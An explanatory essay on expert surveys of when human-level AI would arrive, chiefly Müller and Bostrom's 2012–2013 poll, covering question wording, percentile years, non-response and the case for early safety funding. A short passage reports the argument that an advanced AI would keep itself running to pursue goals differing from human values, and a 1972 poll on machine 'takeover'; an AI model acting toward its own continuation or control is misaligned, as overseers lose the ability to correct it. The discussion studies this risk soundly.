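# The chance of early human-level AI in expert surveys before 2015, and whether it justified funding safety research

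## What the surveys asked and what a median leaves out

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) began in the 1950s from the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of human intelligence. Early researchers soon promised machines with general human ability within a few decades. No such machine appeared, and by the early 2000s most people in the field worked on specific engineering problems and treated the original goal as distant. Between 1972 and 2013, a handful of pollsters asked AI researchers and some interested outsiders when they expected someone to reach that goal.

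Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers at the University of Oxford, ran the best-known poll in 2012 and 2013. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they reported that the median respondent saw an even chance of a machine with broadly human abilities by around 2040–2050, and a 10% chance by 2022. A reader who remembers only the first forecast will overlook the one-in-ten chance of such a machine within roughly a decade of the poll.

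### What "human-level" meant

The pollsters did not all ask about the same kind of AI. AI Impacts, a research project that collects forecasts about AI, gives the exact wording of their questions in *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015). The table shortens the questions and adds a later survey for comparison.

| Poll | What the machine has to do |
|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | Show intelligence at adult human level |
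| Bainbridge, 2005 | Be functionally equivalent to the human brain |
| AI@50 conference, 2006 | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence |
| Klein, 2007 | Surpass human-level intelligence |
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | Pass the Turing test (one of four milestones) |
| Kruel, 2011–2012 | Roughly match humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | Carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human |
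| Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 2016 | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help |

A machine could meet some of these conditions years before others, and experts disagree about the order. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) asked 21 participants at a conference on artificial general intelligence, the branch of AI that aims directly at general ability, about four milestones. These were passing the Turing test (conversing well enough to pass as a human), solving problems as well as a third-grade schoolchild, doing Nobel-quality science, and exceeding humans altogether. Some participants disagreed with the order nearly everyone would guess, in which third-grade ability comes first and Nobel-quality science much later. One argued that Nobel-quality work would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine that poses as a human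 has to hide its superior abilities. Another pointed out that a program might pass a third-grade exam through better language processing without being as intelligent as a third-grader.

Müller and Bostrom avoided the phrase "human-level" because they considered it elusive and expected it to put some respondents off. They also avoided terms already in circulation, such as "singularity", which would have tied the questionnaire to particular groups. Instead they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and defined it by the work a machine can do. This is more concrete than "every aspect of human intelligence", but it left some terms unclear. One expert wrote back that he or she could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most", which could mean most of the professions that exist or the professions that most working people have. A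 machine that did every kind of office work but could not cook, clean or drive might qualify under only one of these readings.

Earlier survey questions also left cost unspecified. *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (Grace, 2015) distinguishes a machine that reproduces human thinking at any price from one that does so at the price of a human worker. The expensive version could plausibly arrive years earlier but would matter much less to employers. It was also unclear what counts as matching humans. *Human-Level AI* (AI Impacts, 2014) gives the example of machines that replace all hairdressers but give very cheap and slightly worse haircuts, which may or may not count as human-level hairdressing. The 2016 survey resolved some of these ambiguities by specifying "every task" and "more cheaply", which set a much higher bar than Müller and Bostrom had. Later dates in later surveys therefore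 do not by themselves show that researchers had become more pessimistic.

Under all the definitions, the first machine to qualify as "human-level" would probably be well ahead of people. Skills develop at different rates, so by the time a machine has the last of the human skills, it will be far better than humans at many of the others, as computers already are at arithmetic. Grace warns that the term "human-level" wrongly suggests a machine roughly equal to people.

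### Percentile years and the cumulative distribution

Müller and Bostrom asked each respondent for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Respondents could pick any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". They had to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption, so their answers leave out the chance that a war or another catastrophe stops the work.

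The three answers are points on one curve, the cumulative distribution. If *T* is the unknown year of arrival, the curve gives for every year *t* the probability of arrival by then:

*F*(*t*) = P(*T* ≤ *t*)

The 10% year is the year in which *F* reaches 0.10, and the 50% and 90% years are defined the same way. The curve never falls, and the probability of arrival between two dates is the difference between the curve's heights at those dates. Someone who answers 2025, 2045 and 2090 gives a 40% chance to the twenty years after 2025, another 40% to the next forty-five years, and 10% to everything later, including "never". The curve need not reach 100%. If someone sees a 20% chance that nobody will ever build HLMI, their curve levels off at 80% and they have no 90% year.

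The 50% year is the median of that person's distribution. It divides the probability in half but doesn't show how either half is spread. In 1982 the biologist Stephen Jay Gould learned that he had a cancer with a median survival of eight months. *The Median Isn't the Message* (Gould, 1991) explains why this didn't mean he would probably be dead in eight months, as many patients would assume. Half of the survival times fall between zero and eight months, but the rest can stretch over years. Statisticians call such a distribution right-skewed. Gould looked up the length of the right tail and concluded from his age and early diagnosis that he had a good chance of being in it.

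A person's probability curve for when HLMI will arrive will usually have a long late tail too, since none of the probability can lie in the past and some of it may lie centuries ahead. Gould cared about the late tail because it meant he might live longer, but someone preparing for a possible danger needs to look at the early dates.

### Two forecasters who agree on 2050

Two invented forecasters in 2013, Alice and Bob, both give human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Alice gives it a 10% chance of arriving by 2020, while Bob doesn't reach 10% until 2045.

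Their forecasts differ widely for most of the next three decades. Alice sees a 10% chance of arrival within seven years and assigns another 40 percentage points to the thirty years after that, up to 2050. If she spreads those points evenly, her probability of arrival reaches about 21% by 2028 and 43% by 2045. Bob's probability stays below 10% until 2045, and he assigns 40 percentage points to the five years that follow.

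Suppose a piece of protective research takes fifteen years and is useful only if it is finished before the machine exists. If it starts in 2013, it ends in 2028, and if it starts in 2030, it ends in 2045. On Alice's view, waiting until 2030 raises the chance that the research comes too late from 21% to 43%. On Bob's view, waiting raises it by at most ten points, and by almost nothing if he thinks the machine is very unlikely to arrive in the 2020s or 2030s. Bob can reasonably work on other problems until 2030 and come back when researchers know more about what such a machine will look like, but Alice has a much weaker case for waiting. A poll that reported only 50% years would show them in complete agreement.

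The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. A third forecaster who gives human-level AI a 10% chance by 2020 and a 50% chance by 2100 would look like a sceptic in that poll, but she has the same reason as Alice to care about the years before 2020.

### The share of people and the probability each person holds

Some of the polls recorded one date per person. At AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of the field, the organizers asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 6 chose "within 10 years", 50 chose "more than 50 years", and 50 chose "never".

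Those 6 people were 5% of the respondents, which is different from a 5% chance of arrival by 2016. The probability they gave to arrival by then could have been almost anything. If all 123 respondents had seen a 10% chance of arrival within ten years but thought a later date more likely, none would have ticked the early box when asked for one date, and the poll would have shown 0%. It is also unclear how the respondents understood the question. AI Impacts notes that people asked to predict when something will happen may or may not give the year by which they think it has a 50% chance of happening.

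Economists ran into the same confusion earlier, in surveys of professional forecasters. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, used a survey that collected both single figures and probabilities from the same people. They distinguished consensus, how close the forecasters' figures are to one another, from uncertainty, how widely each forecaster's probabilities are spread. Forecasters can agree closely even when each is very unsure, or disagree sharply even when each is confident. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2006), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, added that people with different beliefs can give identical single figures, as in the case of Alice and Bob.

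The confusion affected the debate about AI. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked colleagues when superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, would arrive. He found that 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", called this period "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and concluded that few experts regarded AI as a threat. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had chosen that answer and did regard AI as a threat. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked anyone about danger. Their objection seems right, and the format of the question was also a problem, because a person who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence within 25 years would choose the same answer as a person who saw none.

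Polls that ask for percentile years avoid this problem, but their results still combine proportions of respondents with probabilities, which readers have to keep separate. Müller and Bostrom published a chart with one curve for each of the three confidence levels. The 10% curve shows, for each year, the proportion of respondents whose 10% year was that year or earlier. It crosses one half around 2022, so about half of the respondents gave HLMI at least a 10% chance of arriving by then. This does not mean that the chance was one half, or that the group had agreed on 10%. The "median respondent" is also a composite, since the person with the median 10% year may not be the person with the median 50% year.

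### The danger, and the people who thought it remote

AI safety research in 2013 was a very small field, concerned mainly with machines that did not yet exist. Its central worry was loss of control. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* summarizes Bostrom's argument that much more intelligent machines could follow HLMI very quickly. Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that the harm would be a side effect of a machine using all available resources to pursue its goals, so the machine would not need to be malicious. Human values are hard to state precisely, so those goals might differ from what people want, and a capable machine would have reason to keep itself running to achieve them. Researchers at his institute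 and a few others, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, studied how to prevent such a loss of control.

Many prominent AI researchers thought the effort was premature. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, convened a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future. Its chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was sceptical about any large-scale loss of control and suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". The roboticist Rodney Brooks told readers to relax in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). In a passage reproduced by Wei (2014) in *Human-level AI always 25 years away*, he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next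 few hundred years". Andrew Ng, another well-known researcher, compared such worries to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Brooks's claim is much stronger than a late median estimate. He denied that early HLMI had any probability worth considering, and if he was right, there was little reason to hurry. Someone who merely thinks that HLMI will probably come after 2050 can still think an earlier arrival is likely enough to matter. The AAAI panel was sceptical but still thought that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable.

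Not all advocates of safety research relied on an early date. Muehlhauser wrote that he and Bostrom expected HLMI later than the surveyed scientists did. He wanted work to begin because he thought that making such machines safe would take several decades of research and coordination. His argument depends on an estimate of how long the research takes, while the argument from the 10% year holds only if the early probability is real and large enough to matter. A funder in 2013 could have accepted either argument, both or neither. But a median around 2040–2050 could not settle the matter, because it is compatible with either a negligible or a substantial chance of HLMI in the next ten or twenty years.

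## The Müller and Bostrom poll of 2012–2013

Between late 2012 and mid-2013, Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people to fill in a short online questionnaire. It included a question about the year by which there would be a 10% chance of human-level AI. They received 170 responses, and the median answer to this question was 2022. How useful that estimate was to a funder depends on who answered, how much they disagreed, and what those who didn't respond would have said.

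### The four groups

Müller and Bostrom approached four groups with different backgrounds.

| Group | Whom they invited | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% |
| AGI | Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence and its risks | 72 of 111 | 65% |
| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% |
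| TOP100 | The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 29% |
| All | | 170 of 549 | 31% |

Müller organized the PT-AI conference in Thessaloniki in October 2011, and its participants received the questionnaire more than a year later. Most of them were theorists who did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily. The AGI group met in Oxford in December 2012, at conferences that Müller and Bostrom hosted or organized, and received the questionnaire about ten days later. Most of its members did technical work and believed that the field should return to its original goal of general intelligence.

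The other two groups mostly had no connection with the pollsters. The Greek association admits only published AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom could not get its members' individual addresses, so they wrote to its mailing list in April 2013. For the TOP100, they took a ranking from Microsoft Academic Search in May 2013, replaced the authors who had died, and searched the web for e-mail addresses. The ranking counted citations from all years, which favours researchers with long careers. The group was older and more senior than the average academic, and many worked in the United States.

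Response rates were much higher among people who had met the pollsters, so the two conference groups supplied 115 of the 170 responses. The blog Slate Star Codex later complained that the poll had oversampled experts at "weird futurist conferences". That description suits the AGI group better than the PT-AI group, whose conference had invited one of the best-known critics of AI as a keynote speaker. Müller and Bostrom wrote only once to people who belonged to more than one group but counted their answers in each, so the 170 responses may come from slightly fewer people.

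Most of the 170 respondents had relevant training. Computer science was the main discipline of 107, philosophy of 20, and psychology or cognitive science of 14. They rated their expertise in technical AI work at an average of 6.26 on a scale from 0 to 9.

### What the respondents saw

The questionnaire had four questions about AI and three about the respondent. Müller and Bostrom kept it short to get more answers. The first question asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, partly so that people would think about what such a machine requires before they estimated when it would arrive. Respondents could tick several. Cognitive science came first with 48%, while artificial neural networks got 40% and large datasets 36%. About a third ticked methods that are "currently completely unknown". The groups gave similar answers, except that 46% of the AGI group and nobody in the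 TOP100 chose whole brain emulation, which means copying the workings of a particular brain into software. Müller and Bostrom had wondered whether supporters of some approaches would expect HLMI later than others, but they found no relevant correlation.

The second question asked for the three percentile years, using the definition of HLMI and the assumption of undisturbed scientific activity described earlier. Respondents' comments show that they read the definition in different ways. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, an anonymous respondent asked whether a system built for a single profession would count. If it did, this person thought, researchers might already have reached the target, depending on how finely one divides the professions. Another thought that a bundle of narrow programs might meet the definition without being generally intelligent. Caspar Bowden asked whether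 the machine needed a body, since a program could be an ordinary accountant but not a tennis player.

These differences affect the 10% year in particular. Someone who would accept a bundle of narrow programs has a reason to give an early date even if they think general intelligence is very far off, so some of the early answers may reflect a less demanding reading of the definition. J. Mark Bishop, by contrast, thought the definition required one system to handle most professions at the same time, and said that this forced him to answer "never".

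Müller and Bostrom had chosen neutral wording to avoid putting people off, but their invitation was less neutral. The letter to the TOP100 gave the full title of Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, in which the results would appear, so a sceptic who read it would have known what kind of argument the answers might support. The letter also asked people to respond even if they considered the exercise misguided.

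### The dates

The table gives the median year for each group, with the mean in brackets.

| Group | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2023 (2043) | 2048 (2092) | 2080 (2247) |
| AGI | 2022 (2033) | 2040 (2073) | 2065 (2130) |
| EETN | 2020 (2033) | 2050 (2097) | 2093 (2292) |
| TOP100 | 2024 (2034) | 2050 (2072) | 2070 (2168) |
| All | 2022 (2036) | 2040 (2081) | 2075 (2183) |

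The four groups nearly agree on the year by which human-level AI has a 10% chance of arriving, with medians from 2020 to 2024. The PT-AI group doubted that progress would be easy, but its median was only a year later than the AGI group's. The medians differ by up to ten years for a 50% chance and 28 years for a 90% chance.

This matters for the complaint about futurist conferences, because the poll's best-known number, the combined 50% year of 2040, depends heavily on the AGI group, which supplied 72 of the 170 responses. Without that group, the combined median would be about a decade later, between 2048 and 2050, because the median of a pooled sample always lies between the lowest and highest medians of its parts. For the same reason, the 10% year would stay between 2020 and 2024, so it would hardly change.

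Some secondary sources give the wrong years for the TOP100. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives 2022, 2040 and 2075, which are the years for all respondents. The longer AI Impacts list of surveys and *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, make the same mistake. The paper and the book, *Superintelligence* (2014), both give the correct years, 2024, 2050 and 2070. The error puts the 50% year for the most-cited researchers ten years too early.

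### Why the means are later

In every row, the mean is later than the median. Respondents could give years from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers can raise the mean a lot, and no early answer can be extreme enough to offset them.

Suppose five people are asked by what year they see a 10% chance of human-level AI, and they answer 2018, 2020, 2022, 2030 and 2200. Their median is 2022 and their mean is 2058, although four of the five answered 2030 or earlier. One late answer can raise the mean more when the group is small and the range of permitted answers is wide. If one of the 29 TOP100 respondents changed an answer from 2034 to 5000, the group's mean would rise by about a century, while the median would move by at most one place in the ranking.

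The mean 10% year of 2036 is therefore a poor guide to what a typical respondent thought. Unlike the median, though, it shows that some respondents placed even a 10% chance far in the future.

### The "never" answers

Two people (1.2%) chose "never" for the 10% year, seven (4.1%) for the 50% year, and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% year. Those 28 thought there was more than a 10% chance that nobody would ever build HLMI, but not all of them thought it was impossible.

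Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, apparently including the medians. This makes almost no difference to the 10% year, since adding the two "never" answers would move the median by only one place in the ranking. It matters more for the 90% year, which had 28 of them. If all 170 respondents answered the question, the median without those 28 is around the 71st of 142 answers. Counting "never" as later than any date would move it to around the 85th of 170, so the median 90% year for the whole sample was probably later than 2075.

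Even without this correction, Bostrom thought the respondents had put too little probability on late dates. A 10% chance that HLMI would still not exist in 2075, or even in 2100, seemed too low to him.

The "never" counts are hard to reconcile with the answers to the first question, where 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, ticked the statement that no method will ever contribute to HLMI. Anyone who meant this literally should have ticked "never" for all three years, but only two people ticked it for the 10% year. Some of the 30 may have misread the statement or skipped the question about dates.

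### How widely the individual answers spread

The results page on the PT-AI website gives a median, mean and standard deviation for each group, but not each person's years. Still, the standard deviations reveal how late some of the answers must have been. If a set of numbers has a smallest value *m*, a largest value *M* and a mean *μ*, its variance (the square of the standard deviation) can be no larger than

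(*μ* − *m*) × (*M* − *μ*)

Half of the PT-AI group expected a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2023 or earlier, but the group's answers had a mean of 2043 and a standard deviation of 81 years. Since no answer could be earlier than 2012, a standard deviation that large requires at least one answer of about 2250 or later (81² ≤ 31 × (*M* − 2043), where *M* is the latest answer).

The TOP100's answers were closer together, with a median of 2024, a mean of 2034 and a standard deviation of 33 years. The same calculation shows that at least one of them didn't expect the chance to reach 10% until about 2080 or later.

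The comments on the PT-AI website show a similar range of opinion. Hiroshi Yamakawa of Fujitsu Laboratories expected neuroscientists to work out the remaining principles of the brain by 2019, and HLMI to follow between 2017 and 2025. Marios Daoutis called the next 50 to 100 years "the foreseeable future" for HLMI. Robert Wenzel, who had attended AI conferences since the 1990s, had seen no significant progress in that time. Roman Yampolskiy thought the date was irrelevant, because HLMI could arrive in 20 years or 500 and people should worry about its impact. Respondents were promised on the form that their numerical answers would stay anonymous even if they signed their comments, so the comments cannot be matched with the years they gave.

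Several respondents doubted they could answer. Rolf Pfeifer found it extremely hard to do better than "mere guessing". Benjamin Kuipers thought the most important factor was obstacles nobody had yet imagined. He compared HLMI with the mathematician David Hilbert's plan to mechanize mathematics, which looked much more plausible in 1900 than in 1935, after Kurt Gödel proved that it could not fully succeed. Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in machine learning, objected to the questions themselves, which he said "invite us not to think carefully".

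A person who feels this unsure should spread their probability widely, which often means giving some to early dates. Many of the respondents who gave a 10% chance of HLMI by around 2022 may have done so only because they couldn't rule it out. Their answers are still probabilities, but they are weaker evidence than the same answer from someone who knows of a particular route to HLMI by that date.

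### Superintelligence and long-run impact

Respondents answered the last two questions on AI on the assumption that HLMI would exist at some point. For one, they estimated the probability that machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years of HLMI. For the other, they divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". In the table, the figures for superintelligence are medians and those for impact are means.

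| Group | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 10% | 60% | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI | 15% | 90% | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| EETN | 5% | 55% | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 5% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 10% | 75% | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

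The answers differed greatly between groups. Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI. This fairly describes the AGI group, whose median probability was 90%, but the TOP100 group put it at 50%. Müller and Bostrom also reported a chance of about one in three that the long-run effect would be bad or extremely bad, and used this to argue for research into the risks. The figure was 35% or 36% in the two conference groups and about 20% in the other two.

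Respondents put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 18% on average overall, and at 8% in the TOP100 group. The lower figure is still very high for such an event, but it is a mean from only 29 people. It could have come from 29 people who each answered 8%, or from two or three who were almost certain of catastrophe and a large majority who answered zero. A median would have helped tell these cases apart, but the paper gives none for this question.

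Other versions of the impact results have been published. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, the chart in Bostrom's book shows medians rescaled to add up to 100%. The overall figures on the PT-AI results page add up to 110%. The paper's figures are the ones to use for comparing groups.

The question also required some people to reason from a premise they rejected. Tom Ziemke complained in his comment that the questionnaire made sense only for people who believed HLMI was possible, and that answers from "non-believers" would be very hard to interpret. The paper's heading adds to the difficulty by describing these results as the impact of superintelligence, although respondents had to judge the impact of HLMI. Someone who expected machines to stay near the human level for a century would have judged a rather different impact from someone who expected superintelligence within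 two years.

Bostrom gave higher probabilities than the typical respondent to superintelligence arriving soon after HLMI and to an extremely good or extremely bad outcome.

### The people who did not answer

The TOP100 results had the most public appeal. In the World Economic Forum article mentioned earlier, Muehlhauser introduced them as a survey of the world's most-cited living AI scientists, who strongly expected HLMI this century but found it very hard to say when. But 71 of the 100 scientists had not answered. A 29% response rate is not unusual for this kind of survey. AI Impacts lists 21% and 15% for the much larger surveys of 2016 and 2023. The worry is that people who think HLMI is impossible or a confused concept will be less willing to answer a survey about when it will arrive.

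At least one person refused for exactly this reason. Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the PT-AI conference, was a philosopher who had argued since the 1960s that the AI research of his time rested on mistaken ideas about intelligence. He replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He considered any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided because he believed all work in AI had failed, and he thought even drawing up the questionnaire was a biased waste of time. His 10% year would surely have been very late, or "never", but it is not in the data.

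Müller and Bostrom tried to find out whether other non-respondents thought the same. They picked 28 at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the TOP100, and pressed them by personal e-mail to answer. They left out the AGI group, which they thought was already biased towards early dates, and the Greek association, because they couldn't tell which members had answered. Three people answered, one from PT-AI and two from the TOP100.

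The years given here are calculated from the differences the paper reports between these three answers and the existing results. The PT-AI respondent gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2031, eight years later than the group's median. The two TOP100 respondents' average years were 2015 for a 10% chance, 2025 for 50% and 2030 for 90%. They were far more optimistic than their group, whose median year for a 90% chance was 2070. Müller and Bostrom said the sample was too small for a confident judgement, but that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later.

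The check can't show much more than that. Suppose three quarters of the silent TOP100 authors had later 10% years than the group's median. Two authors drawn at random would both be on the early side one time in sixteen, which is unlikely but possible. The three people who replied were also not a random sample, because 25 of the 28 people Müller and Bostrom chose at random still didn't answer. People who felt as strongly as Dreyfus would be the least likely to answer a second request, so the follow-up probably missed the people it was meant to find.

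Later polling gives some reason to think sceptics were missing. Etzioni's 2016 poll on superintelligence had a 41% response rate. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 25% of the 80 answers were "never" and none were "in the next 10 years". In Müller and Bostrom's poll, only 4.1% thought the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%. But Etzioni asked about a harder milestone and allowed only one answer per person. Someone who picked "never" in his poll might still have given HLMI a 10% chance by some date, so missing sceptics can explain only part of the gap, and nobody knows how much.

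About 15 of the 29 TOP100 respondents saw at least a 10% chance of HLMI by 2024. Depending on the views of the 71 who did not respond, the total among the 100 most-cited authors could be anywhere from about 15 to about 86, though both extremes are implausible. If a quarter of the non-respondents held this view, compared with about half of the respondents, the total would be about 33. The median year given for a 10% chance would then be later than 2024, perhaps much later, but a third of the field's most-cited authors would still have seen at least a 10% chance of HLMI within about eleven years.

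## Other polls and interviews, 1972–2012

In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the median year for a 10% chance of human-level AI was 2022. The poll had 170 respondents, many of whom had attended the pollsters' own conferences. Similar polls of other groups since 1972 can be used to check whether the early date was peculiar to that sample. Most of the older polls are not very useful for this because they asked each person for a single date. Three polls between 2009 and 2012 asked when the chance would reach 10% and 90%, and their medians are close to Müller and Bostrom's. The economist Robin Hanson instead asked experts how far their fields had already come. Based on their answers, he expected human-level AI much later than most of the polls' respondents did.

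### Michie's poll of 1972

Donald Michie, a well-known AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, concluded that nobody had an objective basis for predicting how fast machine intelligence would develop. As a substitute, his 1973 paper *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. They estimated how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at adult human level. Michie printed the results as a graph and wrote almost nothing about the method. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is not clear that he ran the poll himself.

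Müller and Bostrom reprinted the five points on the graph under the heading "Percentage": 0 for five years, 1 for ten years, 17 for twenty years, 19 for fifty years and 25 for more than fifty years. These numbers add up to 62, which is odd for percentages but natural for a count of people in a poll of 67. If they are counts, only five respondents skipped the main question, compared with about 25 if they are percentages of all 67. Ordinary rounding also couldn't produce 17%, since 11 people are 16% of 67 and 12 are 18%.

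Other accounts of the poll support reading Müller and Bostrom's figures as head counts rather than percentages. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, gives the number of respondents as 63, one more than the sum of those figures. AI Impacts describes the respondents as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. That description fits groups of 17, 19 and 25 people, but it would be strange for a poll in which more than a third gave no answer.

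*Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) reports a Delphi study, in which experts usually answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Participants estimated when particular AI products would exist as prototypes and when companies would sell them. The paper also contains a table on human-level AI. AI Impacts reproduces this table beside Michie's graph and thinks both report the same poll. Grace found that a collection of AI forecasts kept by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had listed the table as a separate survey, apparently by accident. The table should not count as independent support for Michie's results.

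If the figures are head counts, 29% of those who answered expected human-level AI within 20 years, 31% chose 50 years, and 40% chose more than 50. A reader who takes the figures as percentages will put the first group at only 18% and may assume the missing 38% answered "never".

The median answer in the 1972 poll was 50 years, or 2022. Coincidentally, 2022 was also the median year by which Müller and Bostrom's respondents, four decades later, gave human-level AI a 10% chance. Grace cites the poll as evidence against the common belief that early AI researchers were absurdly optimistic. Respondents in most later surveys placed human-level AI 30 to 40 years away, so the computer scientists of 1972 were, if anything, more cautious. She adds that the respondents seem to have had only five options, and that some who would have said 35 years may have rounded up to 50. The poll also took place more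 than 15 years after the field began, when researchers had already seen some early hopes fail, so it is weak evidence of what they had expected in the 1950s.

Only one of the 62 expected human-level AI within ten years. But, as with AI@50, nobody recorded how likely the others thought that was.

Respondents also rated the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Most respondents nevertheless thought that success in machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life. A sizeable minority of computer scientists therefore already shared the concern about losing control of machines that some researchers held forty years later, in 2013.

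### Three polls that asked for one date

In the next poll on AI Impacts' list, from 2005, William Bainbridge asked 26 contributors to reports on "converging technologies" (nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science) when the computing power and scientific knowledge needed to build a machine equivalent to the human brain would exist. Most contributors seem to have come from government, national laboratories, universities and companies, and few worked on AI. Their median answer was 2085, the latest median in any of these polls that gives an exact year. The machine itself could be built later.

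At the AI@50 conference in 2006, participants voted with wireless devices during the sessions. The organizers never published the results, but Müller had taken part, and he and Bostrom later obtained the results. Of the voters, 7% chose a date within 25 years and 19% a date within 50. The rest split equally between "more than 50 years" and "never".

These answers are more sceptical than they look, because the question asked for the *earliest* date, which should be no later than a respondent's best guess, and usually earlier. Later summaries dropped the word "earliest" and shortened the question to "when will computers be able to…".

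Two other questions from the same day got quite different answers:

| Earliest date at which… | Votes | Within 25 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 123 | 7% | 41% |
| We understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought | 89 | 28% | 21% |
| We understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought | 110 | 25% | 14% |

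It is strange that so many more people expected the knowledge needed to simulate human thought than expected the simulation itself. The phrase "every other aspect of human intelligence" in the first question is a likelier explanation than an expected delay between gaining the knowledge and using it, because a delay doesn't explain why people chose "never". AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cites Muehlhauser's suggestion that some voters took the question to include consciousness. Someone who thinks no machine will ever be conscious could answer "never" and still expect machines to do most human jobs, which is all that Müller and Bostrom's definition requires.

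Muehlhauser also suspected that many of the voters were students. The conference had attracted prominent researchers, including every living participant of the 1956 meeting where the field began, but it had also brought in graduate students with military research funding. The results don't separate the students' votes from the researchers'.

Bruce Klein's online poll of August 2007 received 888 answers, more than all the other polls from 1972 to 2013 put together. Klein, an entrepreneur who worked for an artificial general intelligence company and the Singularity Institute, asked when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. The median answer fell between 2030 and 2050. Little is known about the respondents except that they were Klein's acquaintances or had come across his site, and *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) describes them as mostly AI optimists. The large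 sample makes the poll a more precise estimate of what such people think, but not more representative of AI researchers.

These three polls were held within about two years of each other. Their medians range from 2030–2050 to 2085, with the AI@50 median somewhere after 2056. The pollsters asked different people about different kinds of machines, so the polls cannot show how much of the spread is real disagreement about AI.

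### Three polls that asked for probabilities

The first of the three took place at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in Washington in March 2009. This is the poll in which 21 participants disagreed about the order in which AI would pass the Turing test, pass the third-grade exam and do Nobel-quality science. Eleven of them were academics, including six doctoral students. The others mostly led research at independent organizations or worked for companies, and one was a patent attorney. All but four of the 21 said they were doing AI research.

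Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, adapted their questionnaire from earlier studies of expert judgement, in particular one on how airborne particles affect the climate. Participants gave the years at which they saw a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance of each milestone, along with a best guess. The medians for three of the milestones were:

| Milestone | 10% year | Best guess | 90% year |
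|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade exam | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |

Later summaries treat a participant's best guess as the year by which they thought human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving. This is probably right for most participants, but AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that at least one seems to have meant something else.

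The median 10% year is the same for all three milestones, even though the best guesses are up to fifteen years apart. The participants may have thought that a breakthrough by 2020 would bring all three at once, but it is at least as likely that many chose 2020 because it was a round number about a decade away. Sandberg and Bostrom noticed that respondents to their own survey typically rounded to the decade. With answers this coarse, a difference of two or three years between median 10% years means very little.

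"Passing the Turing test" was also ambiguous. Some participants asked how long the conversation would last, and the pollsters told them to assume one hour rather than five minutes, because a simple chatbot might pass a five-minute test. Even an hour of ordinary conversation requires less of a machine than most human professions do, so the AGI-09 dates should be somewhat earlier than the dates the same people would give for HLMI.

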